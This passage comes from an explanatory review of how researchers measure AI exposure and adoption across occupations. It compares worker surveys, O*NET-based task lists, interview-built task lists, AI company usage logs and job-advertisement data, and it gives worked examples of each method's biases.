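*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) scores each occupation's exposure to successive stages of AI and compares the scores with adoption rates from the same survey. Exposure to machine learning before generative AI does not explain who uses generative AI now. The increase in an occupation's exposure between stages predicts adoption better than the level of exposure does.

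Sampling error explains little of the gap between scores and use. Occupations' adoption rates correlate at about 0.8 between survey rounds. By a standard formula for repeated measurements, pooling four rounds leaves only about 5% of the variation to chance, at least in the larger occupations. Estimates for small occupations are less precise. A rate of 50% based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points.

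### Exposed workers who don't use AI

Bick and colleagues fitted a line predicting occupations' AI adoption rates from their Eloundou scores and looked for the occupations furthest from it. Clerical jobs are well below the line. It predicts that 54% of receptionists use AI, but only 8% do. The predicted rate is 61% for medical secretaries and 56% for data entry keyers, but the actual rates are 17% and 27%. Some other occupations use AI more than predicted, including computer and office machine repairers (76%, against a predicted 36%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49%, against 21%). Because some occupations had so few respondents, a few of these gaps are probably due to chance.

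To explain the pattern, Bick and colleagues assume that a worker uses AI for a task only if the gain outweighs the difficulty of adopting it. Some obstacles come with the task, such as rules about confidential records. Others come with the worker, such as weak computer skills or little freedom to change how she works. The clerical workers plausibly face large obstacles of both kinds, while repairers and chief executives mostly decide for themselves how to work. The survey doesn't directly measure privacy rules or autonomy, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

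European data give it some support. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) covers 35 countries and finds that exposure turns into use more often among workers who have formal qualifications, do more abstract tasks and have a say in their organization's decisions. Exposure also turns into use more often in countries where training is widespread, though 35 countries are too few to separate the effect of training from other differences between them.

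*Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh, Rodriguez and Veldkamp, 2026) uses a representative 2024 survey of German workers, linked to administrative records. According to Bick and colleagues, it also finds that exposure scores predict adoption only moderately well. The paper's model explains this by comparative advantage. People in an exposed occupation may not use AI if they are still better at the work than AI is, or if AI costs too much to use. If AI halves the time needed to write a letter, a claims adjuster who writes letters for six hours a day saves three hours, while a bank teller who writes one ten-minute letter a day saves five minutes. The teller may never bother to learn the tool, even though both letters get the same exposure rating.

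Low adoption among receptionists could also mean that AI has replaced some of them, because the survey only asks people who have jobs whether they use AI. If a clinic installs an AI system that answers the phone and keeps one receptionist to greet patients, she can truthfully say that she doesn't use AI. The system still does much of what the clinic's receptionists used to do, and those who lost their jobs are no longer in the survey's figures for receptionists. Worker surveys measure workers' own use of AI, so they may miss AI that employers use in place of workers.

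Much of the variation in AI use is between individual workers. The activity someone is doing explains about 11% of the variation in whether they use AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13%, but also accounting for the individual worker raises it to 44%, so some people use AI for most of what they do and others for nothing.

Bick and colleagues suspect that workers learn to use AI on one task and then extend it to others. Among AI users, those who already used it six months earlier now use it for about 0.4 more activities than other users in the same occupation. But people who are eager to adopt AI would show the same pattern even without such learning. The team therefore predicted each worker's AI use in her other activities from how much other people use AI for those activities. When this predicted use is 10 points higher, the worker is 5 to 7 points more likely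 to use AI for a given activity. But the estimate falls to about 1 point, with a margin of error of almost 7, when the team compares only people in the same detailed occupation, because people with the same occupation code report activities too similar for the method to work.

### What the ten activities leave out

That similarity arises partly because the questionnaire shows everyone with the same detailed code the same ten activities. Workers can report that they don't do an activity O*NET lists, but they can't add one it doesn't list. A paralegal who spends half her week checking AI-written contracts can only tick the nearest activity or leave that work out.

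Wrong codes have the opposite effect. If a bookkeeper picks a code for financial analysts, she sees ten analyst activities and ticks perhaps two. She then appears in the data as an analyst who does few of them, which exaggerates the differences among analysts. Nobody can tell from the published figures which of these errors is larger.

Bick and colleagues checked whether ten activities are enough by comparing how common each activity is in their survey with how common it would be if every worker did everything O*NET lists for their occupation. The correlation is 0.88, so cutting the list to ten does little damage. But the check can't detect work that O*NET omits, because O*NET is the benchmark. Like most exposure scores, the checklist also doesn't record how much time people spend on each activity.

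Other worker surveys use the same task lists. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), mostly from Stanford University, held short audio interviews to find out which tasks workers want AI agents to take over. Workers could explain how much control they wanted to keep, but the tasks they discussed came from O*NET.

### Interviews that start from the worker

Two members of that team, Erik Brynjolfsson and Diyi Yang, have since helped to build task lists from scratch. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) used an interview system to ask 132 workers in six occupations about their everyday work. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the interviews produced 2,726 task descriptions, which the researchers combined into 202 statements. Of these, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET (the missing tasks mentioned earlier), and 58 refined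 an existing description. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated how relevant and important the tasks were.

Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202 statements, though O*NET has not necessarily added them to its public database. The review was also not fully independent, because Phil Lewis, a co-author of TaskNet, works for the O*NET program.

The researchers then tested the new list, TaskNet, on descriptions from workers whose interviews they had not used to build it. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks these workers reported, while O*NET covered 79%, so the share of missing tasks fell by about half.

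Some of this improvement comes simply from having more statements. O*NET has 118 for the six occupations, so TaskNet's list is about 70% longer. The test workers also presumably described their jobs to the same interview system, which would favor a list written from such descriptions. Job advertisements are a more independent test, and there the advantage nearly disappears. As EconoTimes reports, TaskNet matched 72.5% of the activities in advertisements and O*NET matched 70.2%. (Advertisements are not an ideal yardstick either, because they describe jobs incompletely.)

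TaskNet matched only 75% of the 118 O*NET statements, so about 30 listed tasks did not come up clearly in the interviews. Some may be obsolete. Others may be real but rare. With about 22 interviews per occupation, a task that one worker in fifty performs would usually not come up.

Few of the gaps seem to be due to AI. EconoTimes cites a research post by Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models, which attributes five new or changed tasks to AI adoption. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Even if all five are among the 79 missing tasks, the other 74 are ordinary work that O*NET left out for other reasons. EconoTimes does not state Mercor's role in the project, which matters because the company earns its money from AI developers who want descriptions and examples of professional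 work.

With the new lists, estimates of AI exposure rose for some occupations and fell for others. For example, a hypothetical occupation with 20 listed tasks, 10 of them exposed, has a score of 0.50 if all tasks count equally. Adding 13 tasks from interviews, the average number added per occupation in the study, raises the score to 0.61 (20/33) if 10 of the new tasks are exposed and lowers it to 0.39 (13/33) if only 3 are. Because the error can go either way, a researcher can't correct O*NET-based scores by a fixed amount and would need interviews for each occupation.

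Interviews in six occupations can't show how large the errors are in the other 900 or so. TaskNet also still produces a single task list for everyone in an occupation. The 2,726 individual descriptions may be more useful than the 202 statements for studying how work varies within an occupation, because they still show which worker does what.

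## Logs of conversations with AI systems

AI companies can see from their logs what people do with their systems. The logs hold millions of conversations and include uses that workers forget to mention in surveys or that no questionnaire lists. But a log rarely records the user's occupation, so researchers infer it from the text. The logs also cover only people who chose that company's system, who are an unrepresentative sample of workers.

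### From a conversation to an occupation

Researchers use a language model to label each conversation with an O*NET task or work activity. They then count the conversations under each label and assign the counts to the occupations that list it. A request to fix a spreadsheet formula can count toward accountants or software developers, depending on the label. Other economists use the totals as exposure scores in payroll studies and productivity estimates.

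The best-known studies, from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, count different things. The table combines details from *Where can AI be used?* (2026) and from Bick and colleagues, who compared the logs with their own worker survey.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | Microsoft (Copilot) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate sample | 1 million conversations | 200,000 conversations | 1 million conversations |
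| What counts as one use | A whole conversation | A whole conversation | One message, read with the ten before it |
| Possible labels | Nearly 19,000 O*NET tasks | 332 work activities | 332 work activities |
| Labels per use | One | Every one that matches | One |

There are too many tasks for Anthropic's classifier to compare at once, so it works down through three levels of task groups. If it picks the wrong group at the top level, it can't reach the right task.

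In Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues matched Copilot conversations to O*NET's 332 work activities. They had GPT-4o summarize each conversation in the style of an O*NET activity, ranked all 332 activities by their similarity to the summary, and then asked the model whether each one matched. They did this separately for what the user wanted and for what Copilot did. Someone who asks how to clear a paper jam wants to repair equipment, while Copilot gives instructions, so the conversation can count toward repairers or toward trainers. The average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on Copilot's. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which covers Microsoft's workplace version of Copilot, found averages of 1.7 and 3.3, but it also used a different classifier model.

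OpenAI's choice to count single messages gives more weight to tasks that take many attempts. Bick and colleagues express the problem in a formula. If a task makes up a share ω of all work, a fraction a of that work involves AI, and each AI-assisted instance takes n chats, then

chats about the task = ω × a × n

Suppose drafting e-mails is 10% of work and fixing code is 2%, and people use AI for 40% of each, with all these shares measured in the same units of work. If an e-mail takes one message and a bug takes ten, the log has twice as many messages about code as about e-mails. A reader who treated message shares as adoption rates would conclude that AI use is more common in coding, although the rates are equal.

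The first studies from Anthropic and OpenAI also left out employer accounts, though both companies have since published data on business use. The latest Anthropic Economic Index release, from June 2026, covers ordinary chats, the Cowork and Claude Code products, and traffic from software that firms connect directly to Claude. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in that release that it can't conclusively identify users' jobs. The data also omit use of Claude through other companies' services.

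Even a million conversations spread thinly over O*NET's task list. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) found that Anthropic's data linked conversations to 3,364 task statements. For 1,066 of these, Anthropic had filtered out all information on how people worked with Claude. That left 2,298 tasks, about 12% of the list, for studying how people use AI.

### Observed exposure

In Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, two Anthropic researchers combine usage logs with the Eloundou scores from 2023. Their measure, observed exposure, gives each task a value between 0 and 1. As Mouchel and colleagues write it out, the value for task i is

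rᵢ = [at least 100 work-related uses] × [Eloundou rating of at least 0.5] × αᵢ

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weight αᵢ runs from 0.5, if people use Claude only as an assistant, to 1, if Claude does the task with little human input. The occupation's score is the average of its task values, weighted by Claude's estimates of the time workers spend on each task.

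An invented claims clerk shows how the parts interact:

| Task | Share of time | Uses in the log | Eloundou rating | Automated share of uses | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to customers | 30% | 4,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Enter claim details | 40% | 500 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.9 |
| Check claims against policies | 20% | 90 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Inspect damaged property | 10% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The clerk's score is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. Ten more conversations about checking claims would take that task over the threshold, give it a value of 0.5 and raise the score to 0.64. But the 4,000 conversations about letters add no more to the score than 100 would. The score therefore measures how much of the job appears in the log at all, and is a poor measure of how many clerks use AI.

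The threshold of 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of roughly 4 million uses. If Anthropic doubled the sample and kept the threshold at 100, a task with 60 uses would have about 120 and pass, so observed exposure would rise without any change in how people work. Massenkoff and McCrory also divide the count among nearly identical O*NET tasks. If they do this before applying the threshold, two such tasks that share 150 conversations would get 75 each, and neither would pass.

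The newer score uses the 2023 Eloundou ratings as a filter, which can only lower a task's score. Suppose many people now photograph storm damage and ask Claude to assess it, and the classifier labels these conversations as property inspection. Even with 300,000 uses, the task would still score zero because the 2023 ratings classed it as beyond AI's abilities. The ratings were based on the assumption that a model could read at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts, so the filter probably excludes more real use as AI improves. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings.

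The filter matters less than it might, because so far it discards only about 3% of Claude usage. The other 97% is for tasks that the 2023 ratings considered feasible, although these are only a little over half of all O*NET tasks. This concentration is good evidence that the ratings are informative about which tasks AI can do.

Most tasks have an observed exposure of zero. Mouchel and colleagues matched observed exposure to their own task ratings and found a positive value for only 7.6% of the matched tasks. Zero can mean that AI doesn't help with the task, that workers haven't adopted it, that they use another company's system, or that the task is too rare to reach 100 uses. For example, authorizing drug refills is fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Pharmacists may well use specialized software instead.

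In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure covers 33% of the work, while theoretical exposure covers 94%. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, and 30% of American workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks and lifeguards. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes with different thresholds and weights. But all these versions use the same company's logs and nearly all the same labels, so comparing them can't reveal errors in the logs or labels.

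### Labels that fit many occupations

O*NET's lists mix statements about a basic activity, such as editing documents, with statements about a purpose, such as doing research. Workers usually do several basic activities for one purpose, and only the purpose may appear on their occupation's list. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyze data for a paper. In O*NET this belongs under researching topics in her area of expertise. A classifier given only the chat will probably assign it to an activity about analyzing data to find trends, which isn't on the list for economics professors.

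Some classifiers are designed to match conversations to tasks very loosely. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) labels WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Its published instructions tell the model to keep any task with the same core skill, "even if the domain or wording differs". In one of its examples, calculating an equilibrium constant matches a task about calculating amounts of chemicals. Loose matching makes sense for measuring which skills people use AI for, but it is a poor way to identify their occupations.

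The effect is clear in Bick and colleagues' comparison of the logs with the Real-Time Population Survey, which starts from each worker's occupation. They calculated each of the 332 activities' share of all AI use in each data set. The table gives the largest activity in each data set and the share of workers whose occupation lists it.

| Activity | Worker survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Workers whose occupation lists it |
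|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gather information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Direct an organization's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

More than 15% of the OpenAI chats are labeled as editing documents, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list that task. Far more workers than that edit, but in most occupations O*NET treats editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. The label therefore often describes the chat correctly, and the error occurs when researchers assign the chats to occupations.

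Suppose a log has 1,000 conversations about editing, of which 50 come from people in occupations that list editing as a task and the rest from lawyers, nurses and managers. Assigning the conversations to occupations by task credits the occupations that list editing with all 1,000, 20 times their real number, and credits the lawyers, nurses and managers with none. The same thing can happen in observed exposure, where 100 lawyers editing their own writing can push an editor's task over the threshold.

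The survey is not a perfect yardstick either. Its figure of 0.1% for editing is surely too low, because a nurse who uses AI to edit a leaflet usually has no box to tick for it. Bick and colleagues are careful on this point and describe the two kinds of data as not cleanly comparable. (One of them, David Deming, is also a co-author of OpenAI's study, so this isn't a case of outsiders dismissing company data.)

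The logs also differ from one another. Across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft logs and the worker survey, the pairwise correlations between activity shares range from 0.08 (Anthropic and Microsoft) to 0.38 (OpenAI and Anthropic). The survey's correlations are 0.11 with OpenAI, 0.34 with Anthropic and 0.10 with Microsoft.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because a few very large categories dominate them. A single activity produces between 50% and 64% of the squared difference between the survey and each log. When Bick and colleagues compare only the ranking of the activities, the correlations rise to between 0.35 and 0.69. The survey and the logs therefore rank activities in a moderately similar order, but use is much more concentrated in the logs, where the ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use, compared with 22% in the survey.

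Merging the 332 activities into nine broad groups raises the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to 0.94, which suggests that their classifiers mostly confuse neighboring activities. It also raises the survey's correlation with each of them to nearly 0.6. But Microsoft's data still correlate weakly with the other sources, at between 0.04 and 0.26. Microsoft's conversations came from Copilot in the Bing search engine, whose users may have looked things up more often.

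Anthropic's June release contains evidence of the labelling problem. The company linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their sessions. Managers were 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions had a management occupation label. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing. Managers may also use Claude less often than programmers or answer surveys more readily, which could explain some of the gap, but these effects would have to be very strong to explain all of a nearly sixfold difference.

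Researchers could avoid part of the problem by not linking the most general task labels to occupations. According to Bick and colleagues, a 2026 OpenAI study by Chin and Richmond did this by marking widely shared tasks such as editing as generic. Anthropic's June release also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, using more than 30 categories such as explanations (17% of chat and Cowork conversations) and documents or reports (15%). A classifier can usually identify the output without information about who requested it.

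### Whose conversations the log contains

Better labels would still leave the problem of who uses the platform. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, measure it with a ratio:

platform share of an occupation / workforce share of the occupation

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32.3% of consumer Claude conversations, a ratio of conversation share to job share of about 9.5. They account for 51.7% of the traffic that firms' software sends to Claude, a ratio of about 15. Food preparation and serving occupations account for 8.8% of jobs but 0.7% of consumer conversations, a ratio of 0.08. More data from the same platform would make these ratios more precise but would not bring them closer to 1.

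Yin and Ogut then tested how much the choice of platform changes an estimate of AI's effect on employment. They used 13.1 million survey records of Americans from 2015 to 2024 and compared changes in employment after 2022 between occupations with high and low scores. They repeated this with ten variants of a log-based score, built from consumer Claude, business Claude and Copilot data. The table shows six of the ten. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the employment rate for a one-standard-deviation increase in the score.

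| Score | Estimated change in employment |
|---|---|
| Consumer Claude, December 2024 | −0.12 |
| Consumer Claude, February 2026 | −0.22 |
| Copilot | −0.19 |
| Copilot, reweighted to the workforce | −0.11 |
| Observed exposure | −0.14 |
| Observed exposure, reweighted to the workforce | −0.01 |

Yin and Ogut report a 1.9-fold range, from −0.12 to −0.22, excluding the two reweighted variants, one of which is close to zero. The two consumer Claude estimates differ only because the score changed. The employment data stop in 2024, before nearly all of the conversations took place, so the larger estimate can't mean that AI had started to destroy more jobs.

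The sample differs somewhat between variants because some scores cover fewer occupations. The number of records varies from about 8.6 million to 12.3 million, and the missing occupations tend to be highly skilled. Part of the 1.9-fold range may therefore come from differences in coverage.

Yin and Ogut rebuilt the observed-exposure score in two versions, one from consumer conversations and one from business traffic. In three releases of data, the consumer version gave a negative estimate of the effect on employment and the business version gave a positive one. Yin and Ogut attribute the change of sign to the different users, since the model, classifier and ratings are the same.

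This evidence is weaker than it sounds because none of the positive estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the change of sign depends on the method of calculation. When Yin and Ogut used each occupation's share of conversations directly, without the Eloundou ratings and task weights, consumer and business data both gave clearly negative estimates. Business traffic also differs from consumer traffic in more than its users, because it comes largely from programs that run the same task thousands of times.

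To try to remove the effect of who uses the platform, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by the ratio of its platform share to its workforce share. This shrinks the observed exposure estimate by 93% and the Copilot estimate by 42%. They conclude that the true effect lies between the original and reweighted estimates, provided the tasks people bring to the platform are skewed in the same direction as the occupations.

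The 93% probably overstates the bias. Dividing by the ratio makes sense if a score rises in proportion to the number of conversations, but observed exposure stops rising once a task passes 100 uses. Suppose two occupations both have an observed exposure of 0.4. One has 1% of workers and 4% of conversations, and the other has 4% of workers and 1% of conversations. Dividing by their ratios of conversation share to worker share, 4 and 0.25, gives 0.1 and 1.6, but observed exposure is a share of a job's work and can't exceed 1. The second occupation's score rises mostly because the occupation is large. In Yin and Ogut's reweighted ranking, cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top.

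The ratio also depends on the labels. Its numerator is the share of conversations that a classifier matched to an occupation, which may differ greatly from the share of users who work in that occupation. If marketing managers ask Claude to write scripts, the ratio for computing occupations rises. Yin and Ogut treat labelling and user selection as separate problems, but their correction for user selection relies on data affected by the labelling problem.

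Their main point still holds despite these objections. An occupation's log-based score can vary with the platform, unlike the amount of lifting the occupation involves, so a study that uses one platform's score should repeat the analysis with another's.

A similar test weakens one argument for observed exposure. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of ten-year job growth were 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. They found no such relationship for the Eloundou scores alone. Yin and Ogut found that projected growth was 0.70 points lower per standard deviation of observed exposure, and 0.38 points lower after reweighting. When they replaced the score with the share of workers who report using AI in the Real-Time Population Survey, a standard deviation more AI use went with 1.67 points faster projected growth.

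Both results may be right, because the measures cover different things. Many people who use AI themselves work in growing professional occupations, while observed exposure gives extra weight to work that AI does alone, such as data entry. Agreement with a forecast is only weak evidence that a measure is accurate, since forecasters may have read the same research on what AI can do.

### What logs show best

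Logs are much better at showing change over time than any task list, because a company can count conversations every day. Anthropic's earlier reports each used about a week of data. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), for example, covers February 5 to 12. The June release samples continuously and shows patterns that people would expect. Conversations about taxes were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. These patterns make it more credible that the classifiers can detect real changes in what people ask for.

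Over longer periods, changes in the product are hard to separate from changes in work. Computer and mathematical tasks rose from 28% of consumer Claude conversations in the first release to 36% in the third, then fell to 32% in the fifth. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, launched between the second and third releases. Yin and Ogut found that 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking over the 14 months between the first and fifth releases. Few occupations can have changed that much in that time, so a trend in one company's logs is best read as a trend in how people use that company's products.

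Logs also show how people work with AI, which exposure scores don't measure. Anthropic classes a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, such as "translate this document", and as augmented if the user and Claude work on the task together. The January report *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) added measures of the skills involved, the complexity of the task, Claude's autonomy and success, and whether the conversation is for work, study or personal use.

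People can use AI in different ways to produce the same thing. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Across all outputs, Claude's autonomy is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when they make the same kinds of things. The Eloundou rubric would give both blog writers the same rating, although the one using Claude Code delegates much more of the job.

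Comparing logs with how people spend their time can also show which tasks they use AI for disproportionately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a November 2026 Anthropic study of scientific researchers. Data analysis made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Because the study covered only one kind of work, it depended less on guessing occupations than the general index does.

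Finally, logs can capture AI use that doesn't involve workers. Customer service representatives have the second-highest observed exposure of any occupation, largely because firms' own software increasingly sends the representatives' main tasks to Claude. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 30% of these workers say they use AI for their jobs. Similarly, data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67%, but only 27% say they use AI. Software that answers routine calls, like the clinic's in the earlier example, would produce this combination of high exposure and low reported use. The logs don't show whether the software replaced anyone or only answered calls that used to go unanswered.

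## Job advertisements

An occupation's exposure score stays the same until someone updates the task list or the ratings. A job advertisement describes one job on a known date, in the employer's words. Researchers can list the tasks in each advertisement and rate them as they would rate O*NET's tasks. Two jobs with the same occupation code can then get different scores, and a job's score can change when the employer rewrites the advertisement.

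### Newspaper advertisements, 1950 to 2000

Economists first used this approach to study an earlier wave of automation. They already knew that occupations full of routine work, such as bookkeeping and machine operation, had shrunk as a share of employment. But counting workers in each occupation can't show whether the remaining bookkeepers still did the same tasks.

For *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (2019), Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues collected 7.8 million advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They counted words linked to five kinds of task, such as "calculate" for routine mental work, "operate" for routine manual work and "analyze" for non-routine work. They used software to add words that appear in similar contexts, so that a change in employers' vocabulary would not look like a change in the work.

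Between 1950 and 2000, mentions of routine mental tasks in job advertisements fell from 1.89 to 0.85 per 1,000 words, and mentions of routine manual tasks fell from 0.97 to 0.06. All of the decline in routine mental tasks and 85% of the decline in routine manual tasks happened within SOC occupations. Across all five kinds of task, 88% of the change was within occupations, and the other 12% came from workers shifting between them. Advertisements for machinists hardly mentioned computer-controlled machine tools before 1980. By the 1990s they often did, and their mentions of routine manual tasks had fallen from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000 words in a decade, while the job title stayed the same.

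Software assigned this study's occupation codes from job titles, and in a test on recent online advertisements it chose the same detailed code as a commercial data company only 36% of the time. Miscoding makes occupations look more alike, which shrinks the measured shift between them. But Atalay and colleagues repeated the calculation with job titles instead of codes and again got 88%, so miscoding is unlikely to explain the result.

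### Scoring one advertisement

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) used the same idea to study AI. Wang, Wei and Wang started with 188 million US advertisements posted between January 2021 and June 2025, which the company Lightcast gathered from more than 220,000 websites. They grouped these by occupation, industry and seniority and drew a random 5% from each group, which left 9.4 million.

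One language model listed three to ten tasks from each advertisement and linked each task to a skill the advertisement mentioned. It was instructed to use only the text and not to guess from the job title. Tasks linked to a specialized skill, such as a programming language, counted twice as much as those linked to a common one, such as communication. A second model then rated the tasks with a version of the Eloundou rubric, again with half weight for tasks that need extra software.

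One of the advertisements, from February 2025, is for a technical consultant. It has eight tasks with a total weight of 15. Six of them, with a weight of 11, are directly exposed, including building web applications. The other two, with a weight of 4, need extra software. The score is (11 + 0.5 × 4) / 15 = 0.87. The job's code is Computer Occupations, All Other, a residual code of the kind that often has no exposure score. An advertisement for a retail sales associate, by contrast, scores 0.07. (That figure appears to weight all seven tasks equally. With the paper's own weights it would be 0.09.)

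The same model rated every advertisement, including those from before ChatGPT, against the AI tools of 2025, so the average score can change only if the advertisements change. It rose to 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 in 2023 and then partly recovered. The average was 0.404 before ChatGPT's release and 0.389 after it. This small drop is about what would result if employers replaced one in every 27 exposed tasks with an unexposed one.

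The method works wherever employers describe jobs in writing, so researchers outside the United States don't have to use the American task list. *Large Language Models and the Labour Market* (Baranyai, 2026) scored all the advertisements on Hungary's largest job portal. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) used eight language models to rate the tasks in British civil service job descriptions, and found that exposure varied widely within roles as well as between them.

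### Splitting the fall into hiring and redesign

Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they take exposed tasks out of the jobs they still advertise. Wang, Wei and Wang call these hiring reallocation and job redesign. They separate them with a formula that demographers have used since the 1950s. For each group of jobs, let w be its share of all advertisements and E its average exposure, with 0 for the starting period and 1 for the later one. Added up over all groups,

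change = (w₁ − w₀)E₀ + w₀(E₁ − E₀) + (w₁ − w₀)(E₁ − E₀)

Suppose employers post 50 advertisements for accounts clerks, with exposure 0.6, and 50 for home-care aides, with exposure 0.2. The average exposure is 0.40. Later they post 40 for clerks and 60 for aides, and drop some data entry from the clerks' duties, which lowers the clerks' exposure to 0.5. The average falls to 0.32.

| Part of the change | Clerks | Aides | Total |
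|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring reallocation | −0.1 × 0.6 | 0.1 × 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Job redesign | 0.5 × −0.1 | 0.5 × 0 | −0.05 |
| Interaction | −0.1 × −0.1 | 0.1 × 0 | +0.01 |
| **Whole change** | | | **−0.08** |

The interaction is positive here because the redesign applies to only 40 clerks, not the original 50. A researcher who uses fixed occupation scores would measure only the first row, which accounts for half of the fall.

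In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onward, reallocation accounts for 52%, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. Wang, Wei and Wang's abstract presents these as shares of the decline in exposure, but they are shares of the sum of the three effects' sizes, regardless of sign. In the example, the sizes add up to 0.10, so the shares would be 40%, 50% and 10%, although exposure falls by 0.08.

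The paper also relates the 0.015 fall after ChatGPT's release to observable features of the jobs, which gives a better idea of what a fixed occupation score would have missed. Changes in the mix of occupations account for roughly 60% of the fall, so a fixed score would have missed about 40%. Part of the rest comes from a decline in remote jobs, whose share of advertisements fell from 6.1% to 5.1%. Remote jobs have an average exposure of 0.645, compared with 0.386 for other jobs.

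The data company Revelio Labs found a much smaller role for redesign in *The Tasks You Won't See in Job Postings Anymore* (2025). The share of listed tasks that are exposed to AI fell from 29% in early 2022 to 25.5% in early 2025. Shifts between occupations account for 84% of the decline and changes within them for 16%. Different starting dates may explain some of the disagreement with Wang, Wei and Wang. They find almost no redesign before the third quarter of 2023, so a calculation that also covers 2022 should give redesign a smaller share. The two studies also define exposed tasks and occupations differently.

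### What else was happening in 2022

The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole fall in average exposure to AI. In Wang, Wei and Wang's data, more than 25% of the fall between early 2022 and mid-2025 had happened by September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Average exposure dropped by 0.016 in the third quarter of 2023 and regained about 75% of that within a year. Gradual adoption of AI is unlikely to cause such a sudden drop and recovery. Redesign fits an AI explanation better, since it was near zero before that quarter and grew afterward.

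Studies that give each advertisement the score of its occupation have the same problem. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) does this with Lightcast data and Anthropic's usage-based scores. It finds that advertisements for highly exposed occupations began declining relative to others before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023.

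Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, reached a different conclusion for Texas, also using Lightcast data and Anthropic's scores. By early 2025, advertisements for occupations with 10 points more automatable work had fallen by about 8% relative to those for less exposed occupations, compared with before ChatGPT. They compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump in the technology sector alone could not produce the result. But a slump can also change the mix of jobs within an industry, because firms that stop growing need fewer recruiters.

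Wang, Wei and Wang ran a similar check by repeating their split within each industry. Reallocation became somewhat smaller and redesign hardly changed.

### Senior and junior jobs

Occupation scores give a trainee and a department head the same exposure if their jobs share a code. In the advertisements, senior jobs are on average more exposed than junior ones, even within the same occupation. The table shows average exposure before and after ChatGPT's release, and the split from the third quarter of 2023.

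| Level | Exposure before | Exposure after | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.435 | 0.419 | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 0.388 | 0.374 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 0.595 | 0.571 | 71% | 24% | 5% |

Wang, Wei and Wang conclude that senior jobs adjusted earlier and mainly through hiring, while junior jobs adjusted through a broader mix. It is doubtful that generative AI caused the earlier adjustment, because the shift away from exposed senior jobs began in the second quarter of 2022. Rising interest rates are a more likely cause of a change that early. The mix for junior jobs is broader mostly because of the interaction between changes in hiring and changes in exposure. In some groups employers advertised more junior jobs while exposure fell, and in others they advertised fewer while exposure rose.

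The 45% for intermediate jobs needs the most caution. Lightcast marks an advertisement as junior or senior only if its wording is clear, and counts the rest, 87% of the sample, as intermediate. If employers posted fewer advertisements for senior jobs that weren't clearly labelled as senior, the average exposure of the intermediate group would fall, and the formula would count that fall as redesign.

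The New York Fed economists found no clear divergence between the numbers of advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations. The higher exposure of senior jobs therefore doesn't mean that employers are cutting them faster.

### The National Labor Exchange data

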